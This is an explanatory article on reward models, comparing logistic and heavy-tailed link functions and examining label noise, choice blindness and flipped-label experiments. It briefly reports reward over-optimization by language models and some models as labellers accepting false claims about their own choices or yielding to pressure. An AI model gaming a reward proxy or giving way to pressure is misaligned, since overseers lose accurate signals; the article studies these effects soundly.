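# Heavy-tailed links and the robustness of reward models to noisy human comparisons

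## How does a comparison between two responses train a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be higher the better people would judge the response to be. Developers of language models train reward models on comparisons, in which a labeller, usually a person but sometimes another model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Fitting rewards to these choices requires an assumption about how the difference in reward between two responses determines the probability that a labeller prefers one to the other. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that this probability follows a logistic curve. Statisticians have proposed other curves, or links, and some of them, such as the Cauchy and Student-t curves, approach 0 and 1 much more slowly. Under such a heavy-tailed link,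 a surprising choice is less improbable, so it should have less influence on the fitted rewards. If it does, these links would be useful, because labellers make mistakes, contradict themselves and disagree with one another.

### From ranked responses to a reward

Reward models are important because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system towards goals that are hard to write down as a formula. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places RLHF within post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. A program can often check answers in mathematics or code and supply the reward, but RLHF deals with qualities that are hard to check or quantify, such as style. Lambert notes that RLHF data are noisier than ordinary instruction-tuning data.

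The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next they showed the contractors several model responses to each prompt, asked for a ranking, and trained a reward model to predict the preferences. Finally they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earned higher rewards. In simplified form, the last step looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximizes

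$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that it started as, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

The reward model is a converted language model. Ouyang and colleagues took the fine-tuned GPT-3, removed the final layer, which produces word probabilities, and trained the rest to output one number. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter language model, partly because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

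The reward is best known for its use in reinforcement learning, but developers can also use it to filter training data or for rejection sampling, which means sampling many responses and fine-tuning on those with the highest rewards. In each case the reward substitutes for a human judgement that nobody collected. Lambert warns that it is at best a proxy, and that a language model trained hard against it will over-optimize, scoring well in ways people do not like. Labellers' errors in the reward model therefore also affect the language models trained with it.

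People are usually asked to compare responses rather than give them marks out of ten because they are inconsistent in the values they assign, and pairwise choices are a way of handling that, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one or two seconds long. They found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. However, comparisons don't show how much someone likes an item in absolute terms. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) notes that two people can make identical choices throughout even if one likes every item and the other likes none.

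Ouyang and colleagues' labellers each ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. Labelling mistakes are also dependent, because a labeller who ranks the best of nine responses last gets eight pairs wrong.

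### Where the link comes from

The logistic curve follows from a simple account of how people choose, and so do its rivals. Suppose two responses have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. When a labeller reads them, some random disturbance adds to each, so that the labeller actually compares $r_1 + \varepsilon_1$ with $r_2 + \varepsilon_2$ and picks the larger total. Economists call this a random utility model. Response 1 wins when

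$$r_1 + \varepsilon_1 > r_2 + \varepsilon_2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < r_1 - r_2.$$

A person prefers the first response with probability $F(r_1 - r_2)$, where the link $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$. If the two noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, so $F(-z) = 1 - F(z)$. In particular, $F(0) = 1/2$, which means that two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. The noise difference can have any symmetric distribution, and that distribution determines the link.

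The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked this out for normal noise in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He observed that one person comparing the same two things, say two samples of handwriting, gives different answers on different occasions. He concluded that the impression a sample makes must fluctuate, and he spaced his scale so that the fluctuations followed a normal distribution. If each sample's fluctuation has standard deviation $s$, the difference between the two is normal with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. In the simplest case of the Thurstone model, the link is therefore $F(z) = \Phi(z / (s\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Thurstone did not regard the normal curve as final and suggested that other distributions "might be tried".

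To get the Bradley-Terry model, give each disturbance a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$. The total for response $i$ then stays below $x$ with probability $\exp(-\pi_i e^{-x})$. Response 1 wins if its total lands at some $x$ and the total of response 2 falls short of it, so one integrates over $x$:

$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp(-\pi_2 e^{-x})\; \pi_1 e^{-x} \exp(-\pi_1 e^{-x})\, dx.$$

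Substituting $u = e^{-x}$ leaves $\int_0^\infty \pi_1 e^{-(\pi_1+\pi_2)u}\,du$, and hence

$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_1 + \pi_2} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives this derivation and many others, along with an old rationale for the two kinds of noise. The rationale treats an impression as the result of many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the impression is normally distributed, which leads to Thurstone's model; if only the strongest counts, the impression typically follows a Gumbel distribution, which leads to Bradley-Terry. Nobody has shown that labellers reading chatbot answers do either. Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered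 it in 1952, so its history does not settle the question.

The noise term, whatever its shape, has to account for several sources of variation. Thurstone had in mind a single observer whose impressions vary from day to day. He thought the model would extend to a group of judges so long as the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices". In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give a different interpretation for reward models, in which each labeller has fixed biases and the randomness comes from which labeller is assigned the pair.

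When raters disagree, a model fitted to all of them together can hide their individual preferences. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) revisits a small example from the 1952 paper, in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One taster put the first diet far below the other two, and the second taster liked it best. The model fitted to both tasters together showed no significant difference between the diets.

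### The loss, and one comparison worked through

Fitting the model is a matter of maximum likelihood: find the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, let the margin $z$ be the reward of the response that the labeller marked as better minus the reward of the other. The model gives the recorded choice probability $F(z)$, and training minimizes the average over all comparisons of

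$$-\log F(z).$$

With the logistic link, the loss is $-\log \sigma(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$. Christiano and colleagues brought this loss to deep reinforcement learning, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT. A negative margin $z$ means that the reward model gives the rejected response a higher score than the preferred one.

If the reward model currently gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and the labeller prefers the first, the margin is 1. The logistic link gives this choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$, and the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1 - 0.731) = -0.269$, so gradient descent raises the preferred response's reward and lowers the other's. If training could change the two rewards directly, a step size of 0.1 would change each by 0.027, to 2.027 and 0.973.

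If the labeller clicks the wrong button, the margin becomes −1, the probability 0.269, the loss 1.313 and the derivative −0.731. The derivative is 2.7 times as large as it would have been for the correct label, and it moves the rewards in the wrong direction. Maximum likelihood should behave this way if the model is right, since a choice that contradicts the current rewards is evidence that they need to change, but it is a drawback when the label is simply an error. For a general link $F$ with density $f$, the size of the derivative is $f(z)/F(z)$, which is called the comparison weight.

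In practice training cannot move the two rewards directly. It changes the network's parameters $\theta$, and the gradient for one comparison is

$$-\frac{f(z)}{F(z)}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\, r(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta\, r(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. A single label therefore also shifts the rewards of other responses that look similar to the network. There is no avoiding this sharing, because the data are so thin. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had met in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 for each model on average. A response in a typical preference dataset takes part in one. On the leaderboard that comes to about 200 votes for each pair of models on average, enough to drown a bad one. In a reward model's training data a bad label may be the only one on its pair, and only labels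 on similar pairs can correct it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The loss is still $-\log \sigma(z)$, but DPO replaces each reward in $z$ with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where the ratio is between the probabilities that the trained and original models give the response. Another link can replace $\sigma$ here, as in a reward model, so results on DPO are also relevant to heavy-tailed links.

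### The scale of the rewards

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss. This let Ouyang and colleagues shift the rewards so that those for the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

The unit of reward is just as arbitrary. Changing the link to $F(z/s)$ and multiplying every reward by $s$ leaves all the probabilities the same, so comparisons alone cannot reveal how large the noise is, and a reward of 2 has no meaning until the width of $F$ is fixed. Thurstone used the spread of the noise as the unit of measurement, while Sun and colleagues let the rewards absorb the constant.

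The choice of unit matters in reinforcement learning, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty $\beta$, but not when picking the best of several responses, which depends only on the order of their rewards.

It also matters for any comparison between links. The textbook versions of the logistic, normal and Cauchy distribution functions have slopes at zero of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.32, so an experiment that swaps one for another changes the steepness of the curve as well as the thickness of its tails. A network could in principle compensate for the change in steepness by rescaling its output, but a fixed learning rate, weight decay and a single pass over the data all make this harder. A fair comparison therefore uses matched scales, with each link rescaled to have the same slope at zero.

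For the normal link, matching the logistic slope takes a standard deviation of about 1.6. The two then compare as follows.

| Margin $z$ | Logistic: probability of the recorded choice | Logistic: loss | Normal: probability of the recorded choice | Normal: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.31 | 73.5% | 0.31 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 1.31 | 26.5% | 1.33 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 3.05 | 3.0% | 3.50 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 5.01 | 0.09% | 7.05 |

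The normal and logistic curves are almost identical near a margin of zero. This fits the long-standing finding, reported by Bradley and by Hamilton and colleagues, that the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models usually give very similar results in practice. At a margin of −5, however, the normal link makes the recorded choice almost eight times less probable than the logistic link does.

Such margins arise when a labeller rejects a response that the reward model rates far higher, and Christiano and colleagues already doubted that the logistic curve describes human choices in these cases. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random because, they reasoned, the human error rate does not fall to zero however large the gap in reward. The worse of two clips is then chosen at least 5% of the time, whereas the plain logistic curve gives it a probability of 0.67% at a gap of 5 and less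 than 0.01% at a gap of 10. Two links can thus give similar probabilities when the gap is small and very different ones when it is large. Does the shape of $F$ far from zero determine how much a bad label matters?

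## Which heavier-tailed links have statisticians proposed?

Statisticians have tried several symmetric distributions for the noise difference. Herbert David, who wrote a standard monograph on paired comparisons, called this class of models *linear*, as Cattelan explains, although the link $F$ is a curve. The worth of an item in these models corresponds to the reward of a response in a reward model.

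For our purposes, the links in this class differ mainly in their tails. $F(-z)$ is the probability of an upset, in which the labeller picks the response whose reward is lower by $z$. This probability falls to zero under every link as $z$ grows, but at very different rates.

### Five links in order of tail

The table lists the links in their textbook form, before their scales are matched. $B$ is the beta function, and $c_\nu = \nu^{\nu/2-1}/B(\tfrac{\nu}{2},\tfrac12)$.

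| Link | $F(z)$ | $F(-z)$ for large $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $\Phi(z)$ | $e^{-z^2/2}/(z\sqrt{2\pi})$ |
| Logistic | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | $e^{-z}$ |
| Laplace | $\tfrac12 e^{z}$ for $z<0$, $\;1-\tfrac12 e^{-z}$ for $z\ge 0$ | $\tfrac12 e^{-z}$ |
| Student-t, $\nu$ degrees of freedom | $\displaystyle\int_{-\infty}^{z}\frac{(1+y^2/\nu)^{-(\nu+1)/2}}{\sqrt{\nu}\,B(\nu/2,\,1/2)}\,dy$ | $c_\nu\, z^{-\nu}$ |
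| Cauchy | $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan z$ | $1/(\pi z)$ |

When an already large reward gap doubles, the probability that a person prefers the lower-reward response halves under the Cauchy link and falls by a factor of eight under a Student-t link with three degrees of freedom. Under the logistic link the probability is squared, so one in a thousand becomes one in a million. Under the normal link it is raised to roughly the fourth power.

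The logistic and Laplace tails are exponential, so they are heavier than the normal tail. But a heavy-tailed link approaches zero more slowly than any exponential, and of these five only the Student-t and the Cauchy do.

The Laplace link arises if the disturbance added to each reward has an exponential distribution, because the difference between two such disturbances has a Laplace distribution.

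Abbas and Aslam proposed the Cauchy link for paired comparisons in 2009. *Statistical Analysis of the TM–Model via Bayesian Approach* (Aslam, Gilani and colleagues, 2012) lists it among the models that follow from different assumptions about the noise. The Cauchy distribution's tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. It is convenient because the difference between two independent Cauchy noise terms is a wider Cauchy variable.

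Ali and Aslam (2020) later proposed the Student-t link in *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis*. It equals the Cauchy link at $\nu = 1$ and approaches the normal link as $\nu$ grows, so $\nu$ controls how heavy the tails are. Their stated reason for using the t-distribution is that it is "independent of discriminal dispersion", Thurstone's term for how much a person's impressions of one item vary. This is hard to interpret, because a t link needs a fixed width just as a normal link does. They may have been thinking of the t statistic in significance testing, whose distribution does not depend on the unknown standard deviation. They do not mention protection from outliers, which is why statisticians use t-distributions in regression, or that differences in noise between judges can produce a t-distribution.

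They also assume at one point that the impressions of each item follow a t-distribution, and at another that the difference between two impressions does. These are generally separate assumptions, because the difference between two independent t variables follows a t-distribution only in the Cauchy case and the normal limit. The second assumption defines their link.

### Stern's family

*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) offers a better-motivated way to vary the tail. Suppose two players score points at random, at steady rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and the first to reach $r$ points wins. The time a player needs to score $r$ points has a gamma distribution with shape $r$, so the probability that player 1 wins is the probability that player 1's gamma variable is smaller than player 2's.

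Let $z = \log\lambda_1 - \log\lambda_2$. Player 1 wins each point with probability $\sigma(z)$. If $r = 1$, the first point decides the contest, and the model is Bradley-Terry. If $r = 2$, player 1 has to win two points before losing two, which happens with probability $\sigma(z)^2\,(3 - 2\sigma(z))$. At a gap of $z = 2$, the weaker player wins 11.9% of one-point contests but only 3.9% of two-point contests, because luck matters less in a longer contest. As $r$ grows, the rescaled curve approaches the normal curve, and the model approaches Thurstone's.

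For any shape $r$, the link is an incomplete beta function:

$$F_r(z) = \frac{1}{B(r,r)}\int_0^{\sigma(z)} t^{\,r-1}(1-t)^{\,r-1}\,dt .$$

When $z$ is large, $\sigma(-z)$ is close to $e^{-z}$, and the integral gives

$$F_r(-z) \approx \frac{e^{-rz}}{r\,B(r,r)} .$$

The tail is exponential for every value of $r$, so no member of Stern's family is heavy-tailed. This includes values below 1, which can't represent a number of points but still give valid gamma distributions. As $r$ approaches zero, the slope of $F_r$ at the origin approaches $r/2$, and the curve, rescaled to match slopes, approaches the Laplace link. The family ranges from the normal through the logistic to the Laplace.

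### Sums and maxima of signals

Hamilton and colleagues credit Thompson and Singh (1967) with the old rationale for the normal and logistic links, in which an impression is either the average or the maximum of many small signals. The central limit theorem gives Thurstone's normal distribution for the average. For the maximum, extreme value theory allows three limiting distributions, the Gumbel, the Weibull and the Fréchet, and Thompson and Singh showed that all three lead to Bradley-Terry. The Gumbel is the usual case, since it is the limit when the signals are normal, lognormal, logistic or exponential.

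The Fréchet distribution has a power-law tail, like the Cauchy, but it produces the logistic link because in the Fréchet version an item's worth multiplies the noise instead of adding to it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the power-law tail into an exponential one.

The same thing happens in *New order-statistics-based ranking models and faster computation of outcome probabilities* (Baker, 2019), which gives competitors in a race finishing times with a Pareto distribution. This distribution has a longer tail than the exponential, but a competitor's strength rescales the finishing time, so the link in terms of log strength again has an exponential tail. Over the range of shapes Baker fitted, the tail is no heavier than the logistic's at matched scale. Heavy-tailed noise therefore produces a heavy-tailed link only if it is added to the reward.

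Averaging signals can also produce Cauchy noise. The central limit theorem requires signals with finite variance. If very large signals are common enough to make the variance infinite, the average can approach a Cauchy distribution instead. A labeller would then sometimes let one enormous signal, such as a single offensive sentence, outweigh everything else in a response. This is plausible enough for some comparisons, but it supports using the Cauchy to describe honest judgement rather than mistakes.

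*Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) explains that pairwise choices can reveal only the shape of the distribution of the noise difference. They therefore cannot show which mechanism produces the noise. If an impression depended on the weakest signal instead of the strongest, the Gumbel distribution would be mirrored, but the link would still be logistic. This ambiguity is harmless for a reward model because only $F$ enters the loss.

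### Where the curves part

The next table gives the probability of an upset under each of the five links at four differences in reward. Each link is scaled to have a slope of 0.25 at zero, and the Student-t link has three degrees of freedom.

| Link | Scale factor | Difference 1 | Difference 2 | Difference 4 | Difference 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.60 | 26.5% | 10.5% | 0.61% | 0.00003% |
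| Logistic | 1.00 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.034% |
| Laplace | 2.00 | 30.3% | 18.4% | 6.8% | 0.92% |
| Student-t | 1.47 | 27.3% | 13.3% | 3.6% | 0.61% |
| Cauchy | 1.27 | 28.8% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 5.0% |

At a difference of 1, all five probabilities lie within four percentage points of one another, and those for the normal, logistic and Student-t links lie within one point. At a difference of 8, the probability of an upset is one in 20 under the Cauchy link, one in 3,000 under the logistic, and one in 3.7 million under the normal.

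The Cauchy figure of 5.0% almost matches the floor that Christiano and colleagues set by allowing for random answers, but the Cauchy probability keeps falling slowly as the difference grows.

The Laplace row shows that a tail's eventual rate of decay can be a poor guide to its weight at ordinary margins. The Laplace link isn't heavy-tailed, yet it makes an upset at a difference of 8 more likely than the Student-t link does. The Student-t link makes upsets more likely only past a difference of about 10. This is partly because the links are scaled to have the same slope at zero, and the Laplace density peaks so sharply there that it has to be stretched to match the others.

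Instead of matching the curves at zero, the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) picks the scale that brings two curves closest together overall. With a factor of about 1.7, the logistic and normal curves never differ by more than 0.009, but the Cauchy curve stays much further from the logistic. In the book's example with 100 data points, the links gave quite different coefficients, because the coefficients were on different scales, but very similar predicted probabilities.

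Telling the logistic and Student-t links apart takes a very large dataset when the two responses have similar rewards. At a reward difference of 1, the logistic link gives the lower-reward response a 26.9% chance of winning, and the Student-t link gives it 27.3%. Even if the rewards are already known, that gap reaches two standard errors only after about 59,000 comparisons. A sample of 1,000 comparisons would be enough at a difference of 8, where the logistic link predicts 0.3 wins for the lower-reward response, the Student-t link predicts 6 and the Cauchy link predicts 50.

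The difficulty is that few comparisons have reward differences that large. If the differences were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, about 4.6% would exceed 4 in size, and only 0.006% would exceed 8.

### Fits to real data

Hamilton and colleagues cite Chambers and Cox (1967) and Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) for the finding that the normal and logistic models usually fit about equally well. The question in Stern's title also covers other linear models. According to Baker, Stern had already fitted gamma models with different shapes to results from a variety of sports and found that the shape made little difference to the fit. The gamma family has no heavy-tailed members, so those fits don't show how well the Student-t or the Cauchy would fit.

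Ali and Aslam fitted both to 3,727 citations among four statistics journals between 1987 and 1989. The model treats each citation as a win for the cited journal over the citing one. *Communications in Statistics* lost heavily to the other three. For example, it cited *Biometrika* 730 times, while *Biometrika* cited it 33 times. The table shows the model's fit (a lower chi-squared is better) for several values of $\nu$ and the number of upsets it predicted in two of the most lopsided pairings. The last row adds an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, fitted to the same counts by maximum likelihood.

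| Link | Chi-squared (3 degrees of freedom) | p-value | *Biometrika* citing *Communications* (actual: 33) | *JRSS-B* citing *Communications* (actual: 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy ($\nu=1$) | 7.51 | 0.06 | 45 | 16 |
| Student-t, $\nu=2$ | 4.66 | 0.20 | 42 | 14 |
| Student-t, $\nu=3$ | 3.76 | 0.29 | 40 | 13 |
| Student-t, $\nu=4$ | 4.10 | 0.25 | 39 | 12 |
| Student-t, $\nu=30$ | 6.69 | 0.08 | 36 | 10 |
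| Logistic | 4.65 | 0.20 | 38 | 11 |

The Student-t link with $\nu = 3$ fits best, but the data do not reject any of these links at the 5% level, and the logistic fits as well as the Student-t with $\nu = 2$. The chi-squared for $\nu = 3$ is less than one unit lower than for the logistic, which is a negligible difference, especially as Ali and Aslam tried several values of $\nu$ on the same six pairings.

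The two right-hand columns show why no link fits clearly better than the others. A heavier tail comes closer to the 17 citations from *JRSS-B* (the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B*), but it predicts too many from *Biometrika*. The choice of link depends on a few dozen upsets out of thousands of citations, and the ranking was the same for every $\nu$ tested.

A difference does show up with much more data. Baker analysed 20,552 matches, comprising 85,132 sets, from women's tennis at the four Grand Slam tournaments between 1968 and 2016. The normal link fitted better than the logistic by 65.5 units of log-likelihood, far more than chance would produce. Even so, by Baker's rough calculation, using the normal link instead of the logistic raised the average probability assigned to the actual winner of a set by only 0.0004. The normal link has a lighter tail than the logistic,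 and the best fit within the gamma family was also at the normal end, the furthest from the Laplace. This is some evidence against heavier tails in top-level tennis, but labellers comparing chatbot answers can record the wrong winner by mistake, which doesn't happen in top-level tennis.

*Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons* (Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell, 2025) gives evidence that the link matters more than this. It estimates the function that turns two competitors' strengths into a probability of winning, along with the strengths themselves, instead of choosing a curve in advance. Estimates using smooth polynomials and a small neural network agreed closely across 11 real datasets. The functions were steep, almost step-like, for dominance contests among monkeys, dogs, baboons and mice, where the stronger animal nearly always wins, and flatter for human sports and games,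 where there are more upsets.

They also simulated bets with a bookmaker on men's tennis matches in 2023 and 2024, using a function estimated from matches in 2021 and 2022. These bets made a profit, while bets based on the Bradley-Terry model did only slightly better than picking players at random. This result conflicts with Baker's tiny figure less than it seems to, because a bookmaker's margin is thin enough that small improvements in probability can be worth money, and because their function is more flexible than any single curve $F$.

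Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell also conclude that the data do not support a probability that depends only on the difference in strength. That would rule out David's entire class, but their evidence does not establish it, because they measure strength in percentiles, and equal steps in percentile are not equal steps in worth. If worth is normally distributed, the 99th percentile is about four times as far from the 90th, in worth, as the 60th is from the 50th. A Bradley-Terry model plotted against percentiles would therefore also seem to depend on more than the difference in strength.

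Two other proposals also do not assume a particular link. In simulations with 100 items, *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compared a Bradley-Terry model with one that makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. The Bradley-Terry estimates were usually less biased when the noise was logistic, but they were more biased when it was not. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) estimates the link by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The algorithm sorts the comparisons by the difference in strength and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever the curve would otherwise decrease.

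A link estimated in this way has the least data in the tail, where it depends on a few upsets. If some of those upsets are labelling errors, the estimated tail will be heavier than the labellers' real preferences justify. The heavier tail is still right for predicting what a labeller will record, because the recorded choices include the errors.

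## How noisy are human comparisons, and how much does the noise hurt an ordinary reward model?

A heavy-tailed link mainly changes how training treats outliers, meaning comparisons with a large negative margin. How much it can help depends on how many pairs are mislabelled and which ones, because many labelling errors do not produce outliers.

### Five kinds of error

The mildest kind of error is a near-tie decided by chance. If two summaries of the same article are about equally good, a labeller who has to pick one might pick the other a day later. The choice may go against the true rewards, but those rewards differ only slightly, so it is not an outlier.

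Other labels flip for reasons unrelated to the pair, such as when a labeller clicks the wrong button or forgets which response was on the left. These slips are equally common on easy and close pairs, but only those on easy pairs produce outliers.

Gross errors occur particularly on easy pairs. A labeller who does not know the subject may prefer a confident falsehood to an answer that any expert would choose. Software can also cause gross errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of responses rated by a language model. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and the bug was found only by manual inspection, months after release. A gross error is an outlier if the reward model has learned to score the pair correctly. When errors are as common as they were in UltraFeedback, the reward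 model may learn them instead.

Labellers also differ in how careful they are. One who clicks at random to finish sooner gets half the labels wrong, including those on easy pairs. The outliers then come from a few people, and a record of who labelled each pair would help to find them.

Finally, labellers have lasting differences of taste, and biases that they may share. For example, one person may always prefer short answers while most of the others prefer long ones. According to Wu, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that labellers' preferences diverge on over 30% of examples because of systematic factors rather than random noise. A minority taste produces outliers wherever the majority's preference is strong. If most labellers share a bias, the reward model learns it, and the labels of people who don't share it become the outliers.

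A rough calculation shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose again that reward differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If labellers follow the logistic curve, they pick the lower-reward response 22% of the time, but only 0.2% of those choices involve a reward difference above 4. If labellers instead always pick the better response, but a faulty program reverses 22% of their labels at random, 4.6% of the reversed labels involve a difference that large. Both cases have the same number of wrong labels, but the program produces about 22 times as many outliers.

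### How often labellers agree

When a dataset has only one label per pair, we can't directly measure how often a second labeller would have disagreed. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 169,000 comparisons between chatbot responses, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labellers about 63% of the time. When Wu had 50 online workers judge pairs from the same dataset, they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues.

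Turning agreement into an error rate requires an assumption. If two labellers err independently of each other and of the pair, with probabilities $e_1$ and $e_2$, they agree with probability

$$\tfrac12\big[1 + (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)\big].$$

If both err equally often, 63% agreement means each is wrong about 25% of the time, and 73% agreement means about 16%. Wu infers 10–15% noise from the 63% figure, which looks too low, since error rates in that range would give 75–82% agreement.

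But the same 63% would arise if everyone agreed on 26% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. All the disagreement would then be about ties, and no label would be an outlier. If instead a quarter of the labels are wrong regardless of the pair, many of the errors fall on easy pairs. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which of these is closer to the truth.

### What a classifier flags as noise

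Another way to estimate the error rate is to use a classifier to find labels that seem wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for five datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a software library that flags a label when a classifier's predictions favour a different one strongly enough.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
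|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The 39% for HH-RLHF is probably not the share of comparisons that are wrong. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs, and 321,600 is exactly twice that, so Cleanlab apparently judged each response by itself as "chosen" or "rejected". A good response that lost to a better one then looks mislabelled even though the comparison is right. The three datasets with low estimates do not have this problem, because Pan and colleagues took the labels from ratings of single responses. The 48% for SHP may mostly reflect how hard its labels are to predict, since a classifier that cannot predict them at all disagrees with about half of them.

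Even a classifier given both responses could not tell an error from a minority opinion. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one and 30% sincerely prefer the tactful one. With one label per pair, the dataset looks the same as if everyone preferred the blunt answer and 30% of the labels were mistakes. In either case, the classifier learns to predict that the blunt answer wins and can flag the other 30% of labels. Separating errors from minority opinions takes more information, such as who gave each label or whether the same person gives the same answer again. The same limit applies to the mislabelling estimates from Hölder-DPO, a robust alternative to the usual loss.

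### Do people notice a reversed choice?

Wu tested whether labellers would notice if their choices were reversed. Each of the 50 online workers compared 20 pairs of responses and had to justify some of the choices. In four cases, the page asking for a justification showed the response the worker had just rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness" and had found it earlier with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

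Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped cases, or 9%. In 42 cases they justified the substituted response by its own content, in 69 they gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, and in 71 their reasons were too vague to trace to either response. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

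The experiment shows that labellers are unlikely to catch a reversed label themselves, so a faulty interface could go unnoticed for a long time. Participants also differed in how careful they were: 39 of the 50 objected to none of the four swaps, and the other 11 made all 18 objections. The 91% figure does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, or even that this share of the preferences were weak. In 69 cases the reasons fitted the original choice, which suggests that some people remembered it and either missed the swap or didn't bother to object. The page also displayed only one response, whereas professional annotation platforms often keep both in view.

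Replacing people with language models does not remove the problem. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models could reread their earlier reasoning. When Wu removed that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, although six models still detected nearly every false statement. Open pressure was much more effective than a false statement, with the median model changing its choice 91% of the time when Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider.

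### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In the same paper, Wu measured how reversed labels affect an ordinary reward model. Wu trained two networks, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the HH-RLHF training pairs using the logistic loss, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels swapped at random. Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels were left unchanged.

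DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, and stayed above 61% throughout this range. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Wu cites a 2024 paper by Shen, Sharma and Qin as similarly finding that reward models seem robust to random flips below 30–40%.

The margins were much less stable. The average margin halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. A correct fit should produce some shrinkage. If 80% of people prefer a response, a flip rate of 10% leaves 74% of the labels in its favour, so the response still wins, but by less. For near-ties, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the margin by about $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which would halve it at 25%, between the two measured values.

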